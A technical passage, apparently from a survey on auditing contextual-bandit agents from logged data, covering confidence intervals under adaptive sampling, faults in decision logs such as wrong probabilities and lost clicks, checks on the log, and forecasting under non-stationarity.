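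Weighting can't correct the estimates in the example as it stands, because an action that falls behind has no chance of a third trial. If the leader instead gets the third trial with probability 0.9, the expected average for each action is 0.45. Averaging the reward from the first trial with the inverse-probability-weighted reward from the third gives an expected result of 0.5. But with probability 1/80, A fails, B succeeds, and A then gets the third trial and succeeds, which makes A's weighted reward 10 and its estimated success rate 5.

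### Unbiased but not normal

An estimate that is right on average can still have a distribution far from normal, which makes a confidence interval that assumes normality unreliable. In a long log with fixed probabilities, the weighted average is approximately normal. When a learning agent sets the probabilities, whether the average is approximately normal also depends on how they change.

Suppose early luck leads the banner shop's system to show B with probability 0.1 in half of all runs and 0.9 in the other half. After 1,000 rounds, the audit of B has a standard error of 0.052 in the runs with probability 0.1 and 0.017 in those with probability 0.9. Across all runs, the estimates follow a mixture of a wide normal curve and a narrow one. An interval based on the overall spread would miss the true value in about 15 per cent of the runs with the larger standard error and almost never in the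 rest.

Guo and Xu (2025) show in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* that LinUCB, the algorithm tested on Yahoo's news log, can behave this way. In their example, the context is −4 or 1 with equal probability. One action earns 1/2 on average and the other 1/12, whatever the context. The algorithm wrongly models each reward as a slope times the context, with no constant term.

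The fitted slope then depends on where the algorithm has tried an action. If it has tried the better action mostly at −4, the slope settles near −0.12, which predicts a reward of about 0.5 at −4 and a negative reward at 1. The algorithm therefore keeps choosing that action at −4 and the worse one at 1. If it has tried the better action mostly at 1, it keeps choosing that action at 1 and the worse one at −4.

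Guo and Xu simulated 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds. The selection probabilities clustered around two values, and the weighted estimates were clearly not normally distributed. No probability was below 0.01, so probability limits like those in V2 aren't enough to prevent this. When the system chose at random with equal probability, the estimates were close to normal.

The danger to confidence intervals may be smaller than the plots suggest. Each run's standard error is computed from its own log, so it reflects the pattern that run fell into. If the variance settles within each run, even at a level that differs between runs, a classical theorem on martingales implies that the estimate's error divided by this standard error is approximately normal in large samples. For this example, Guo and Xu plot the estimates but don't report how often the intervals miss the true value. The harder case is when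 the probabilities keep changing in response to the same noise that affects the estimates. This can happen when two actions are equally good and the system never settles on one.

Estimates also improve more slowly with more data when an action's probability shrinks towards zero. If that probability is t^(−α) at round t, the variance of the action's weighted average after n rounds is roughly proportional to n^(α−1). For B's audit with α = 1/2, the standard error is about 0.042 after 10,000 rounds. With α = 1, it stays near 0.37 however long the log is, because the growing weights cancel the benefit of more data.

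### Weights that even out the variance

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give each round a second weight, h, chosen before the draw. If Z is the usual weighted error or reward, with or without a doubly robust correction, the estimate becomes

Σ hZ / Σ h.

For a single action, the variance of Z is roughly proportional to 1/p, so setting h to √p makes the variance of hZ roughly constant. The total variance is then predictable even if the probabilities aren't, which makes a normal approximation possible under suitable conditions. When B's probability falls as 1/√t, this choice of h also reduces the standard error slightly, from 0.042 to 0.039.

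With many contexts, the probabilities differ between people as well as over time. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits*, Zhan, Hadad and colleagues (2021) base the second weight on Σ π²/p, which is also the main part of the variance formula for a policy's estimated value. Their variance-stabilising version divides by the square root of this sum, either for each context or averaged over contexts.

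These weights can mislead an auditor of a learning agent because they are valid only if the quantity being estimated is constant. Suppose the agent underestimates B by 0.15 during the first 500 rounds, while showing it half the time, and by 0.03 during the next 500, while showing it 5 per cent of the time. Its average error is −0.09, but weighting each round by √p gives −0.12 because the early rounds count for more. If the rewards are stable, the auditor can still estimate the average error by using the weights to calculate B's value and subtracting that from the agent's average estimate.

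### The simulation based on HeartSteps

Guo and Xu keep the ordinary inverse-probability weights and ask when a normal approximation is valid. Their estimator also handles quantities other than averages, such as the slope of a line. For an action a, it looks for the value of θ that solves

(1/n) Σ [1 if the system chose a, otherwise 0] · g(x, r; θ) / p = 0,

where g is a function whose true average is zero at the right θ. For a mean reward, g is r − θ. The method doesn't require the agent's model of the rewards to be correct, which is what "misspecified" refers to in the title.

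The stability condition concerns the inverse of the selection probability. For some fixed schedule s(t), the quantity

s(t) / p(a | x, history)

must approach a function of the action and context that is the same in every run. If the probabilities stay above a fixed minimum, s(t) can be 1, and it is enough for the probabilities to settle on one policy. They may also shrink according to a schedule, as long as they do so more slowly than 1/t. The theorem further assumes that each round's context and potential rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

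Several common algorithms that ignore the context meet the condition, including Thompson sampling with a suitable minimum probability. The proof for a shrinking minimum probability assumes that one action is strictly best, which is a problem for a trial meant to find out whether the actions differ at all. Guo and Xu prove stability for algorithms that use the context through smooth rules that respond gently to differences in predicted reward. Their results don't cover the contextual Thompson sampling in V2.

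They tested their intervals in a simulation calibrated on V1, not in the field. For each decision, the simulation drew a context at random from the pooled records of the 37 participants and generated a reward from a linear model fitted to their step counts, with added noise. The target was the effect of "dosage", a running measure of recent suggestions, on how well a new suggestion works. The simulated agent saw only a noisy version of dosage.

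After 10,000 decisions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 94.6 to 95.1 per cent of 2,000 runs, depending on which of four selection rules was used to collect the data. Chance alone would account for differences of that size. When the researchers increased the noise in the dosage, the intervals widened and still contained the true value in 94.7 to 95.6 per cent of runs.

This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the simulation leaves out some difficulties of the real trials. It draws the dosage at random, so earlier suggestions can't affect it. The reward model never changes, whereas in V1 the effect of suggestions weakened the longer people took part. The simulated log is also longer than V1's, which had at most 7,770 decision times, and the four selection rules don't include the one used in V2.

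In a separate comparison on five artificial problems, the new estimator, the variance-stabilising weights and another stabilised doubly robust method all had coverage close to the intended level. The new estimator had lower variance in two problems and about the same variance in the other three. Guo and Xu don't claim it is more efficient in general.

### Large samples or guarantees

The main reason to use normal intervals is that they need less data. In the banner shop, the confidence sequence for B was about 40 per cent wider than the normal interval after 1,000 rounds. Narrowing it to the same width would take roughly twice as much data, which is hard to collect when each record comes from a patient. Guo and Xu's theorem also allows unbounded rewards, while the finite-sample intervals described earlier need known limits. Step counts have no obvious upper limit, so an analyst would have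 to impose one to use those intervals.

Finite-sample guarantees are useful because nobody can tell from a single log whether the probabilities would have settled in the same way in another run. Even if they would have, the sample may be too small for the ordinary interval to be reliable. Suppose the shop shows B with probability 0.01 and the auditor stops after 300 rounds. There is a 5 per cent chance that B never appears, in which case the estimated error and its standard error are both zero, and the interval is a single point that misses the truth. This case alone uses up all the error that a 95 per cent interval allows. A guarantee that holds at every sample size has to account for it. A confidence sequence provides such a guarantee and also lets the auditor check the results during the trial.

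Normal intervals therefore make most sense for a trial with a fixed length, a firm minimum probability and a selection rule known to be stable. An auditor who plans to act on interim results, or who cares mostly about rare actions, has good reason to accept the wider interval.

V2 and V3 allow a simpler analysis, because each participant had a separate algorithm that learned only from that person. If the participants are an independent sample, their records are independent too, so the auditor can calculate a weighted average error for each person and apply ordinary statistics to those averages. The normal approximation then depends on the number of participants, not on whether any one person's probabilities settled. With 91 users, the approximation is probably adequate unless a few of them have extreme averages.

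This no longer works if the algorithm pools data across people, because one participant's results then affect another's suggestions. Gazi and colleagues report that normal intervals can still be valid for some smooth selection rules, but they must be wider than for independent participants. How to analyse data from most other pooling algorithms is an open problem.

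## Microsoft's Decision Service: errors in the log

All the methods described so far assume that the log is accurate. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe mistakes that they and others made when building systems that learn from logged decisions. They also present the Decision Service, a Microsoft system they designed to prevent such mistakes. To find out how much the mistakes matter, they added some to a day's records from MSN's home page.

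Editors chose and ranked a pool of articles for the page, and the service decided which one went in the most prominent slot of a section. The context was the reader's location and, for logged-in readers, their age and the topics of stories they had clicked on. The reward was a click. In 33 per cent of decisions, the service drew an article uniformly from the pool. Otherwise it took the one its current model favoured. With 20 articles, the favourite would have a selection probability of about 0.69 and each of the others 0.0165.

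The service released a new model every five minutes because news goes out of date quickly. A policy left unchanged for two days had less than half the click rate of a fresh one. With such frequent updates, the probability of showing an article could jump from 0.0165 to 0.69 between two page views, so the service logged the context, the action and the probability at the moment of decision, under a unique key. If the reader clicked, the browser sent the click with the same key, and the Join Service matched the two. It held every record for ten minutes before releasing it, and entered a reward of 0 if no click had arrived.

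The wait is the same for every article because some clicks take longer than others. Suppose people click on a celebrity story within a minute but take eight minutes to get to a long report. A system that released each click as it arrived would learn about the celebrity story first and favour it for a while.

These records lack the agent's value estimates. But the service stores every model and logs which one made each decision, so an auditor could recompute the estimates if the model predicts rewards and the stored context hasn't changed.

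### Putting faults into a day's data

Agarwal and colleagues assigned 80 per cent of the day's records at random to training and 20 per cent to testing, keeping both parts in time order. They introduced a fault into the training records and trained a policy on them. They then used inverse-probability weighting to estimate the policy's performance on both the faulty training records and the test records. With correct data, the two estimates were always within 5 per cent of each other.

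| Fault | How the researchers imitated it | Gap between training and test estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-delay bias | Moved clicks on the top two articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
| Wrong probabilities | Overrode 10% of the actions | 3.0 times |
| Decision leaks into the features | Added a feature equal to 1 for the chosen article and 0 for the others | 8.7 times |
| Modified feature | Replaced the browsing history in 20% of records with default values | 1.2 times |
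| Deleted feature | Removed the readers' demographic details | 2.4 times |

The gap for reward-delay bias grew to 1.7 times when new data had a constant influence on the learner instead of a shrinking one, probably because the early clicks lost their influence sooner.

These figures are gaps in a policy's estimated value, so they don't directly measure the error in an audit of the agent's predictions. They also depend on the training, which selects policies that score well on the faulty data and so tends to pick those whose estimated value the fault inflates. An auditor who chooses the target policy in advance avoids this selection bias.

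A short calculation suggests why the leaked decision did the most damage. The added feature marks the article that the service chose, so a policy that follows the mark agrees with the log on every visit. Its estimated click rate is the average of r/p, which has an expected value of

Σₐ p(a) · μ(a)/p(a) = Σₐ μ(a),

the sum of the click rates of every article in the pool. With 20 equally popular articles, the estimate would be 20 times too high. The test records have no such mark, so the policy loses its advantage. An audit has the same weakness if the target policy or a recomputed value estimate uses anything that the system recorded after the draw.

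Overriding a tenth of the actions can also have a surprisingly large effect. MSN's editors sometimes lock a breaking story into a slot, and logging systems often record that story with the probability of the article the algorithm drew. Suppose there are 20 articles, and the editors force one story into the slot on 10 per cent of visits, whatever the draw. If p is the logged probability, the average of 1/p across those visits is Σ p · (1/p) = 20. A policy that always chooses the editors' story then has an average weight of 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, when it should be 1. This is close to Agarwal and colleagues' figure of 3.0, but they don't say how they picked the replacement articles, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

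### Recording the wrong probability

The effect on an audit follows from the earlier proof. If the true selection probability is p but the log gives p′, the two no longer cancel, and the expected audit result in a given context is

Σₐ π(a) · [p(a)/p′(a)] · (q(a) − μ(a)).

If the log records an action's probability as p′ when it was p, the action's error is multiplied by p/p′. Suppose the banner shop shows B with probability 0.05, but the log records 0.10. The factor is 0.5, so the audit reports B's error of −0.15 as −0.075. If the true probability were 0.10 and the log recorded 0.05, the audit would report −0.30. A mistake of the same size has little effect on a common action. If A's probability is 0.95 and the log records 0.90, A's error grows by only about 6 per cent. Under the uniform target policy, recording B as 0.10 and A as 0.90 changes the expected result from −0.025 to +0.015.

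Wrong probabilities can't make a perfect agent look wrong on average, because the factors multiply errors of zero. But they can stop errors of opposite sign from cancelling. For the target policy that picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the true errors cancel, but the faulty log gives an average error of +0.033.

An override can make even an exact estimate look wrong if the log attaches the reward to the wrong action. Suppose the log names the article that the algorithm drew, a, but the reader saw the editors' choice, b. The audit then compares the prediction for a with the click on b. If this happens in a share s of the rounds logged as a, it shifts the measured error for a by

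s · [μ(a) − μ(b)].

For example, suppose an agent correctly predicts that 2 per cent of readers will click on an article. In a tenth of the showings logged for that article, readers actually see a breaking story with a click rate of 10 per cent. The audit's result shifts by 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.10) = −0.008, so the agent appears to underestimate the article's click rate by 0.8 percentage points.

Recording both the drawn and the displayed article would expose the problem. If the editors lock the slot before the draw, without regard to what the algorithm would choose, the auditor can leave out the locked visits and report on the rest. This doesn't work if the editors see the drawn article before deciding whether to replace it. If they veto half of B's draws, readers see B only about 5 per cent of the time, but the log may still give its probability as 0.10. Leaving out the vetoed visits would then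 halve B's measured error, as in the shop.

### Why double robustness doesn't help

How well a doubly robust estimate of a policy's value withstands a faulty log depends on its reward model. With a model m and recorded probabilities p′, the bias in a given context is

Σₐ π(a) · [p(a)/p′(a) − 1] · (μ(a) − m(a)).

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Matching Markets* (2025) derives a more complicated bias formula for an estimator that predicts matches in two stages. Part of it has the same structure, in which a term for the models' errors is multiplied by (true probability / estimated probability − 1). In the simpler formula, the bias is zero if p′ equals p or m equals μ.

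If the auditor uses the agent's own estimates as m, the second factor is the negative of the error the audit is meant to measure, so the auditor can't treat it as zero without assuming the answer.

The more accurate a separate model is, the more it limits the damage. Suppose B's true probability is again 0.05, the log records 0.10, and a separate model predicts a click rate of 0.50 for B. The true rate is 0.55, so the doubly robust value averages 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. Subtracting this from the agent's claim of 0.40 gives a signed error of −0.125, which is closer to the true −0.15 than the −0.075 obtained with the agent's own predictions. But a model trained on misattributed clicks would learn the same mistakes and carry them into the audit.

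### Late and missing rewards

Lost rewards can also make correct predictions look too high. If a share ℓ of an action's clicks never reach the log, the action's average reward appears to be (1 − ℓ)μ instead of μ, and its measured error rises by ℓμ. In the shop, losing a tenth of B's clicks would raise B's measured error by 0.055, from −0.15 to −0.095. A correct prediction of 0.55 would appear to be 0.055 too high. An auditor can't tell from the log how many clicks are missing, because the Join Service records 0 both when a click is lost and when nobody clicks.

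The ten-minute wait gives every article the same amount of time, but the log still records a click after eleven minutes as a zero. This is fine if the agent is only supposed to predict clicks within ten minutes. If its estimates are meant to include later clicks, the audit will exaggerate how much the agent overestimates, especially for articles whose readers are slow to click.

Leaving out records whose outcome is still unknown can introduce a different bias. Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, studies classifiers that learn only from labels that arrive within a fixed window, and warns that those labels can over-represent one class. Suppose 10 per cent of payments are fraudulent, and within a month a bank identifies 60 per cent of the fraudulent payments and 90 per cent of the legitimate ones. Among 1,000 payments, it will have confirmed 60 as fraudulent and 810 as legitimate,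 which gives an apparent fraud rate of 6.9 per cent. An agent that correctly predicts 10 per cent will then seem to overestimate by about three percentage points.

A missing label can be informative. For example, a customer who hasn't bought anything after a week is less likely to buy at all. Gaikwad therefore replaces each missing label with its probability given that it hasn't arrived. But the theory assumes that the learner already has those probabilities, and estimating them from incomplete data remains an open problem.

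Some rewards take so long to arrive that a system has to learn from a substitute. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* describes a marketplace that chose among five push messages. The company wanted customers to convert within 30 days, but trained its agent on a same-day signal. Customers with a stronger signal were more likely to convert, yet the messages that produced the strongest signals tended to have the lowest conversion rates. The rank correlation between signal and conversion across messages was about −0.8, but it became positive when the signal was measured over a longer window.

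This is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Five messages ranked at random would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 13 per cent of the time. But the paper shows in a simulation how such a reversal can happen. The substitute had a correlation of +0.77 with the real outcome across individuals, but it ranked the actions in exactly the wrong order. A policy that maximised the substitute did 50 per cent worse on the real outcome than random choice.

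An auditor who checks the predictions against the same-day signal could find them all accurate and miss this problem. To catch it, the auditor would have to keep the log until the conversions arrive and then use the recorded probabilities to compare the messages on that outcome.

### Checking the log

In the search-engine study, Li and colleagues found that verifying the probabilities was one of the most critical steps in offline evaluation, and sometimes one of the hardest. One check is whether the importance weights average about 1, as they should for any target policy that satisfies the overlap condition. For "always B", the average weight estimates the average of p/p′, the factor that distorts B's error. In the shop where 0.05 was recorded as 0.10, the average weight would be about 0.5, and dividing the audit result of −0.075 by 0.5 recovers the true error of −0.15.

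This repair is equivalent to self-normalisation and works only if the factor is constant. Under the uniform target policy, the average weight is 0.78, and dividing by it gives +0.020, which still has the wrong sign. The auditor should not use the logging policy as the target when checking the weights, because every weight is then 1 even if the recorded probabilities are wrong.

Small errors also take a lot of data to find. If B's probability is about 0.1 and the logged value is too high by enough to reduce the average weight by 10 per cent, the shortfall reaches twice the standard error only after about 3,600 rounds. For a probability of about 0.01, it takes about 40,000 rounds.

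In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues applied the weight check to 103 million records from Criteo, an advertising company. Each record describes a banner with one to six products. The system drew the products one after another with known probabilities, so the probability of a whole banner is the product of those probabilities. To save space, the researchers kept every banner that someone clicked on but only a random tenth of the others, so an analyst has to count each unclicked record ten times. Without that correction, the click rate for one-product banners would appear to be about 5.1 per cent instead of 0.54 per cent.

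The next table gives the average weights for a target policy that fills the banner uniformly at random, with normal 99 per cent intervals.

| Products in the banner | Average weight | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.931 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.860 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.877 | 0.389 |
| 5 | 0.373 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.506 | 0.066 |

The average could be 0.373 even if the probabilities are correct. For a five-product banner, the system might choose from up to about 50 products, which can form 254 million ordered lists. The log represents only about 26 million such banners. The uniform policy gives every list the same chance, including many that the system almost never shows. A few of those would have enormous weights, and a sample that misses them has an average that is too low. The interval is also too narrow, because the auditor calculates it only from the weights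 that appeared.

Even for one-product banners, the interval just excludes 1. Lefortier and colleagues restricted their main comparison of learning methods to these banners, where the estimates were most reliable. They warn that self-normalisation can fail badly when the average weight is far below 1. For five-product banners, self-normalisation raises the uniform policy's estimated click rate from 0.59 to 1.57 per cent. It also forces the weights to average 1, so an auditor should check their average before normalising.

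Li and colleagues also suggest comparing how often an action appears with the sum of its recorded probabilities over all rounds. If the log records B's probability as 0.10 in each of 1,000 rounds, B should appear about 100 times. If it appears only 50 times, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose B's real probability is 0.05 for the first 500 rounds and 0.15 for the next 500, while the log records 0.10 throughout. B still appears about 100 times and its average weight is still about 1, but the audit gives B's errors in the second half three times as much influence as those in the first. Checking each half separately would reveal the wrong probabilities, but the auditor has to know where to divide the log.

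The Decision Service seeds its random number generator with the decision's key and an application identifier, so an auditor can repeat any draw and check, without guessing, whether it gives the logged action. Repeating whole runs helped the engineers find missing data and a bug in the learning software. But a match doesn't prove that the draws were properly random. If a system used the customer's identity as the seed, the same customer could get the same draw every time, and the replay would still match.

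To check for lost rewards, the auditor can compare each action's clicks in the log with an independent count, such as the web server's. Extending the ten-minute window on a sample of records would show how many clicks arrive late. The table gives typical results of these checks after 1,000 rounds in the shop, with B's recorded probability always 0.10.

| Fault | Average weight, "always B" | Logged showings of B | Draws that fail the replay | B's clicks missing from the log |
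|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's real probability is 0.05 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B's real probability is 0.05, then 0.15 | 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| A tenth of B's clicks get lost | 1 | 100 | 0 | 5 or 6 |
| Customers see A in a tenth of the rounds logged as B | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All four checks miss the last fault, because it happens after the draw and every click still arrives. To catch it, the auditor would need the page to report which banner it displayed, and could then compare that with the logged action.

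## News and shop logs that drift: past averages and future forecasts

Even a faultless log can mislead an auditor if conditions have changed since the system recorded it. Agarwal and colleagues tested how quickly this happens using three days of MSN data. They trained a policy on the first day's records and evaluated it, without updates, on the next two days. On day 2, its click rate was 73 per cent of that of a policy trained on that day's records. On day 3, the equivalent figure was 46 per cent.

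These ratios compare an old policy with a fresh one, so the old policy's click rate may not have fallen. Day 3 may have had better stories that the old policy had not been trained on. Three days are too few to tell how quickly policies usually become outdated. But within a day, it would have been wrong to call the first policy close to the best available.

Many learning algorithms adapt badly to such changes because they give each new record less influence than the last. MSN's service therefore resets this influence every day. The reset does little harm on a busy site. When Agarwal and colleagues replayed a full day of data, the newly trained policy overtook the editors' ranking after 65,000 decisions, or about a minute of traffic at 1,000 requests a second.

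### The past, the present and next month

An auditor might want to know the agent's average error over the logged rounds, its error now, or its error next month. Knowing the probability of each logged decision is enough to estimate the past average, and some confidence sequences can bound that average even when conditions drift. Estimating the current or future error requires further assumptions.

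Suppose the banner shop runs for ten days with 1,000 rounds a day. It always shows B with probability 0.1, and the agent's estimate for B stays at 0.40. B's true click rate starts at 0.82 and falls by 0.06 a day, reaching 0.28 on day 10. The average click rate is 0.55, so the average signed error is −0.15, with a standard error of 0.016. The audit correctly shows that the agent underestimated B on average over the ten days. But on day 10 the agent overestimates B by 0.12, so raising the estimate to correct the past error would make the current error worse.

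Suppose two shops are identical up to the last logged round, but afterwards every visitor to the first shop clicks on B and nobody in the second does. If the agent keeps its estimate of 0.40, its error next month will be −0.60 in the first shop and +0.40 in the second. Both shops produce the same logs with the same probabilities, so no analysis can tell them apart, however long the log is. A 95 per cent interval for next month's error that is valid in both shops must contain −0.60 at least 95 per cent of the time, and likewise +0.40. It must therefore contain both at least 90 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, it covers every possible error.

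Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that no estimator can converge to a policy's future value, because the log has no data from the future. Estimating the current error has the same problem if conditions might have changed just before the audit.

A limit on the speed of change would help, but it has to come from outside the log. If B's click rate can't move by more than 0.06 a day, an interval for today's error must widen by 0.06 on each side for every day ahead it is meant to cover. A week ahead, that adds 0.84 to the interval's total width, although the full range of possible errors is only 1 wide.

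### Recent windows and discounting

The simplest way to estimate the current error is to average w(q − r) over only recent rounds, using the value estimates the agent recorded at the time. A longer window contains more data but includes more out-of-date errors. The table shows this trade-off for the shop on day 10, when the true error is +0.12. The last column combines the staleness and the standard error into a typical total miss.

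| Window | Expected result | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day | +0.12 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Last 2 days | +0.09 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Last 5 days | 0.00 | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| All 10 days | −0.15 | 0.016 | 0.270 |

If the error drifts steadily by g per round and each term has variance v, the average over the last m rounds lags behind by about gm/2. Its mean squared error is then

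(gm/2)² + v/m,

which is smallest when m = (2v/g²)^(1/3). If the shop's drift were gradual instead of moving in daily steps, the best window would be about 1,100 rounds. With ten times the traffic, the best window would hold nearly five times as many rounds but cover less than half as much time, and the typical miss would fall by about half.

Discounting keeps all the data but gives older rounds less weight, multiplying the weight by some γ below 1 for each round. With γ = 0.999, the weighted average age of the data is about 1,000 rounds. Under steady drift, the discounted average has about the same lag and variance as the average over a window of 2,000 rounds. At 500 rounds after a sudden change, new data make up 39 per cent of the discounted average but only 25 per cent of the window. After 2,000 rounds, the window contains only new data, while old data still have 14 per cent of the weight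 in the discounted average. Shimizu and colleagues credit both windowed and discounted estimators of policy value to a 2019 paper by Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke.

MSN has enough traffic for very short windows. At 1,000 requests a second, with 20 articles in the pool, the service would show even its least favoured article about 5,000 times in five minutes. Complex, a smaller site that used the same service, had about 35,000 events a day, so with the same exploration settings it would show such an article about 580 times a day.

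If conditions change in jumps, the window should ideally begin at the last jump. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization*, look for jumps by comparing the average reward in the w rounds before each point with the average in the w rounds after it. They mark the point with the largest gap, exclude the 2w rounds on either side, and repeat until no remaining gap reaches a threshold c. For a log of T rounds with S stable periods, they prove that this puts at most Sw rounds in the wrong period, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires every period to last more than 4w rounds and every jump to change the logging policy's average reward by at least Δ, where

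Δ/2 ≥ c ≥ √( 2 ln(8T/δ) / w ).

This method can easily miss changes in the rewards of rarely shown actions. If B's click rate dropped from 0.55 to 0.25, the shop's average reward would fall by only 0.03. In a log of 100,000 rounds, with δ = 0.05, the guarantee would require w to be about 147,000, which is longer than the log. An auditor who applied the test only to the rounds that showed B would need about 1,270 of them on each side, or about 12,700 rounds of traffic per side. This works because B's selection probability is constant.

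### Extending a trend

Forecasting next month's error requires the stronger assumption that some pattern in the log will continue. The methods below forecast a policy's reward. If the agent's estimates are frozen, an auditor can subtract the forecast reward from the agent's estimate to forecast its error. If the agent is still learning, its future estimates are also unknown.

In 2017, Thomas and colleagues proposed a method that treats forecasting a policy's value as ordinary time-series regression, and tried it on digital marketing data. Shimizu and colleagues describe a later version, called Prognosticator. The analyst divides the log into periods and uses importance weights to estimate the policy's value in each one, then fits a curve to these estimates by least squares and extends it into the future. The method works if the chosen type of curve describes both the past and the future.

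If the decline continues, a straight line through the shop's ten daily estimates gives the right forecast for day 11: a click rate of 0.22 and a signed error of +0.18, with a standard error of about 0.03. But by day 15 the line predicts a click rate of −0.02, which is impossible. The standard error of that forecast is still only about 0.05 because it doesn't account for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight line.

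A more flexible curve can fit the past better and still forecast badly. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, tested a version of Prognosticator that builds its curve from waves of different lengths. It missed the trend with too few waves, and with too many it fitted the noise and extrapolated poorly. Period length involves a similar trade-off, since short periods give noisy estimates and long ones hide changes.

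### OPEN: when the way things change stays the same

Ordinary regression also gives wrong forecasts if the system's own actions cause the drift. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns 8 for a task if it walks and 10 if it runs. Running wears out its motors and lowers the rewards for both. Suppose the robot does the task once a day and each run lowers all later rewards by 1 per cent. From day 24, a robot that always runs earns less per day than one that always walks. In the log of a robot that mostly runs, the estimated value of walking also falls, so extending that trend would wrongly predict a decline for a robot that only walks.

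Their method, OPEN, works with episodes, which are sequences of decisions such as a day of a patient's treatment. It assumes that a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its performance in the current one, on which policy the system is running, and on chance. Performance can change from one episode to the next, but the rule that governs the changes must stay fixed. The method has four steps:

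1. Use importance weights to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each past episode.
2. Multiply the estimate for each following episode by the weight of the whole current episode, ρ. This corrects for wear that the logging policy caused and the new policy might not have.
3. Fit a rule that predicts the next episode's performance from the current one.
4. Apply the rule repeatedly, using each forecast as the input for the next.

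The third step needs care because the current performance is itself a noisy estimate. Suppose performance stays close to 10 and falls by 2 per cent per episode, so the true multiplier is 0.98. If the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 10, ordinary least squares gives a multiplier of about 0.49, even with more data, and the forecast roughly halves with every episode.

Chandak and colleagues deal with the noise by first predicting each episode's estimate from the one before. The earlier estimate is related to the current performance but not to the noise in the current estimate. In the simplest version, the multiplier is

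θ = Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁ / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁ Ĵᵢ,

where Ĵᵢ is the weighted estimate for episode i. They prove that this converges to the true multiplier if the relationships are linear, the weights have an upper limit, and successive estimates are correlated. A second version, with the same guarantee, weights the squared prediction errors instead of the rewards, which reduces the variance.

The second step is unnecessary if outside events cause all the changes, as breaking news does on MSN. Further problems arise if other parties change their behaviour in response to the system, as advertisers do when they adjust their bids.

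The researchers tested OPEN in simulations of the robot, a car on a hill, insulin treatment for diabetes, and air ambulance dispatch. Each log contained 2,000 episodes, and the task was to forecast a different policy's performance over the next 200. They ran 30 trials for each speed of change and compared the forecasts with the average of 30 simulated futures. They tested OPEN against the wave-based regression, a weighted average of the entire log, and a weighted average of the last 400 episodes.

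The results appear only in graphs. As conditions changed faster, the average over the whole log became more biased, and OPEN generally had a smaller bias than either that average or the regression. In the robot simulation, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once a policy that ran more often took over. But its forecasts were sometimes very noisy when conditions changed rapidly. In simulations where conditions stayed the same, the average over the whole log did best overall. The tested version used the past 400 episodes to make each prediction, while the proof covers only predictions made from one past episode.

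OPEN can fail when past performance shows no sign of a coming change. Chandak and colleagues describe a motor that wears out without any visible effect until it breaks. The log would show steady performance up to the breakdown, so OPEN would forecast more of the same. The simplest version can also fail on a regular cycle, because a middling performance may be on its way up or down. Using two past values can solve that problem, but it doesn't help with the motor. The method also gives no confidence intervals, and the researchers warn that it would be irresponsible to use it as it stands where safety is at stake.

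### Recurring seasons

Click rates on shop and news sites often follow patterns that repeat with weekends, holidays and seasons. Suppose visitors click on B 55 per cent of the time on weekdays and 25 per cent at weekends, while the agent always predicts 0.40. Its error is −0.15 on weekdays and +0.15 at weekends, so the average over a full week is about −0.06. The weekend records are more useful for forecasting next Saturday's error than the weekly average or Friday's data.

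The estimator that Shimizu and colleagues propose, OPFV, uses this idea. The analyst chooses a time feature φ, such as the day of the week. To forecast a policy's value at a future time t′, the estimator takes the average over the log of

[1 if φ(tᵢ) = φ(t′), otherwise 0] / P(φ(t′)) · wᵢ · (rᵢ − f(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)) + Σₐ π(a | xᵢ, t′) f(xᵢ, t′, a).

Here P is the share of logged rounds with the same time feature as t′, and f is a reward model that can vary with time. The formula is a doubly robust estimate with an extra weight. If the time feature is the day of the week, a forecast for Saturday multiplies the correction by seven on past Saturdays and by zero on other days. The policy's actions must satisfy the overlap condition, and the log must include some Saturdays.

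In the basic version, where the mix of visitors doesn't change over time, the bias is the average over matching times of

[μ(x, t, a) − μ(x, t′, a)] − [f(x, t, a) − f(x, t′, a)].

The first bracket is how much the true reward differs between then and the target date, and the second is the difference the model predicts. The model can therefore be wrong about the level of the rewards as long as it predicts the change correctly. But suppose a rival starts a sale and B's click rate drops to 0.15 next Saturday. If the model predicts no change, the forecast stays at 0.25, and the auditor would predict a signed error of +0.15 when the true figure is +0.25.

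A finer time feature usually reduces this bias but leaves fewer matching records. Shimizu and colleagues choose the candidate feature with the lowest sum of estimated squared bias and variance. They estimate each feature's bias as the difference between its forecast and the finest feature's forecast. This method can't detect a change that all the candidates miss. For instance, with only one year of data, nobody can tell a summer effect from a trend that coincided with summer.

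In the main simulation, the log covered one year and the forecasts were for the next. There were ten actions and eight seasons, and a typical log held 1,000 records, or about 125 per season. OPFV followed the seasonal changes in the policy's value, while Prognosticator made large errors in some seasons. OPFV had more variance than estimators that ignored time, but its lower bias more than offset this. When the seasonal component had a weight of 0.2 or less in the reward formula, all the methods performed about equally. The second year repeated the same eight seasons, so the simulation shows how much OPFV gains when its main assumption holds, but not how often real seasons repeat this closely.

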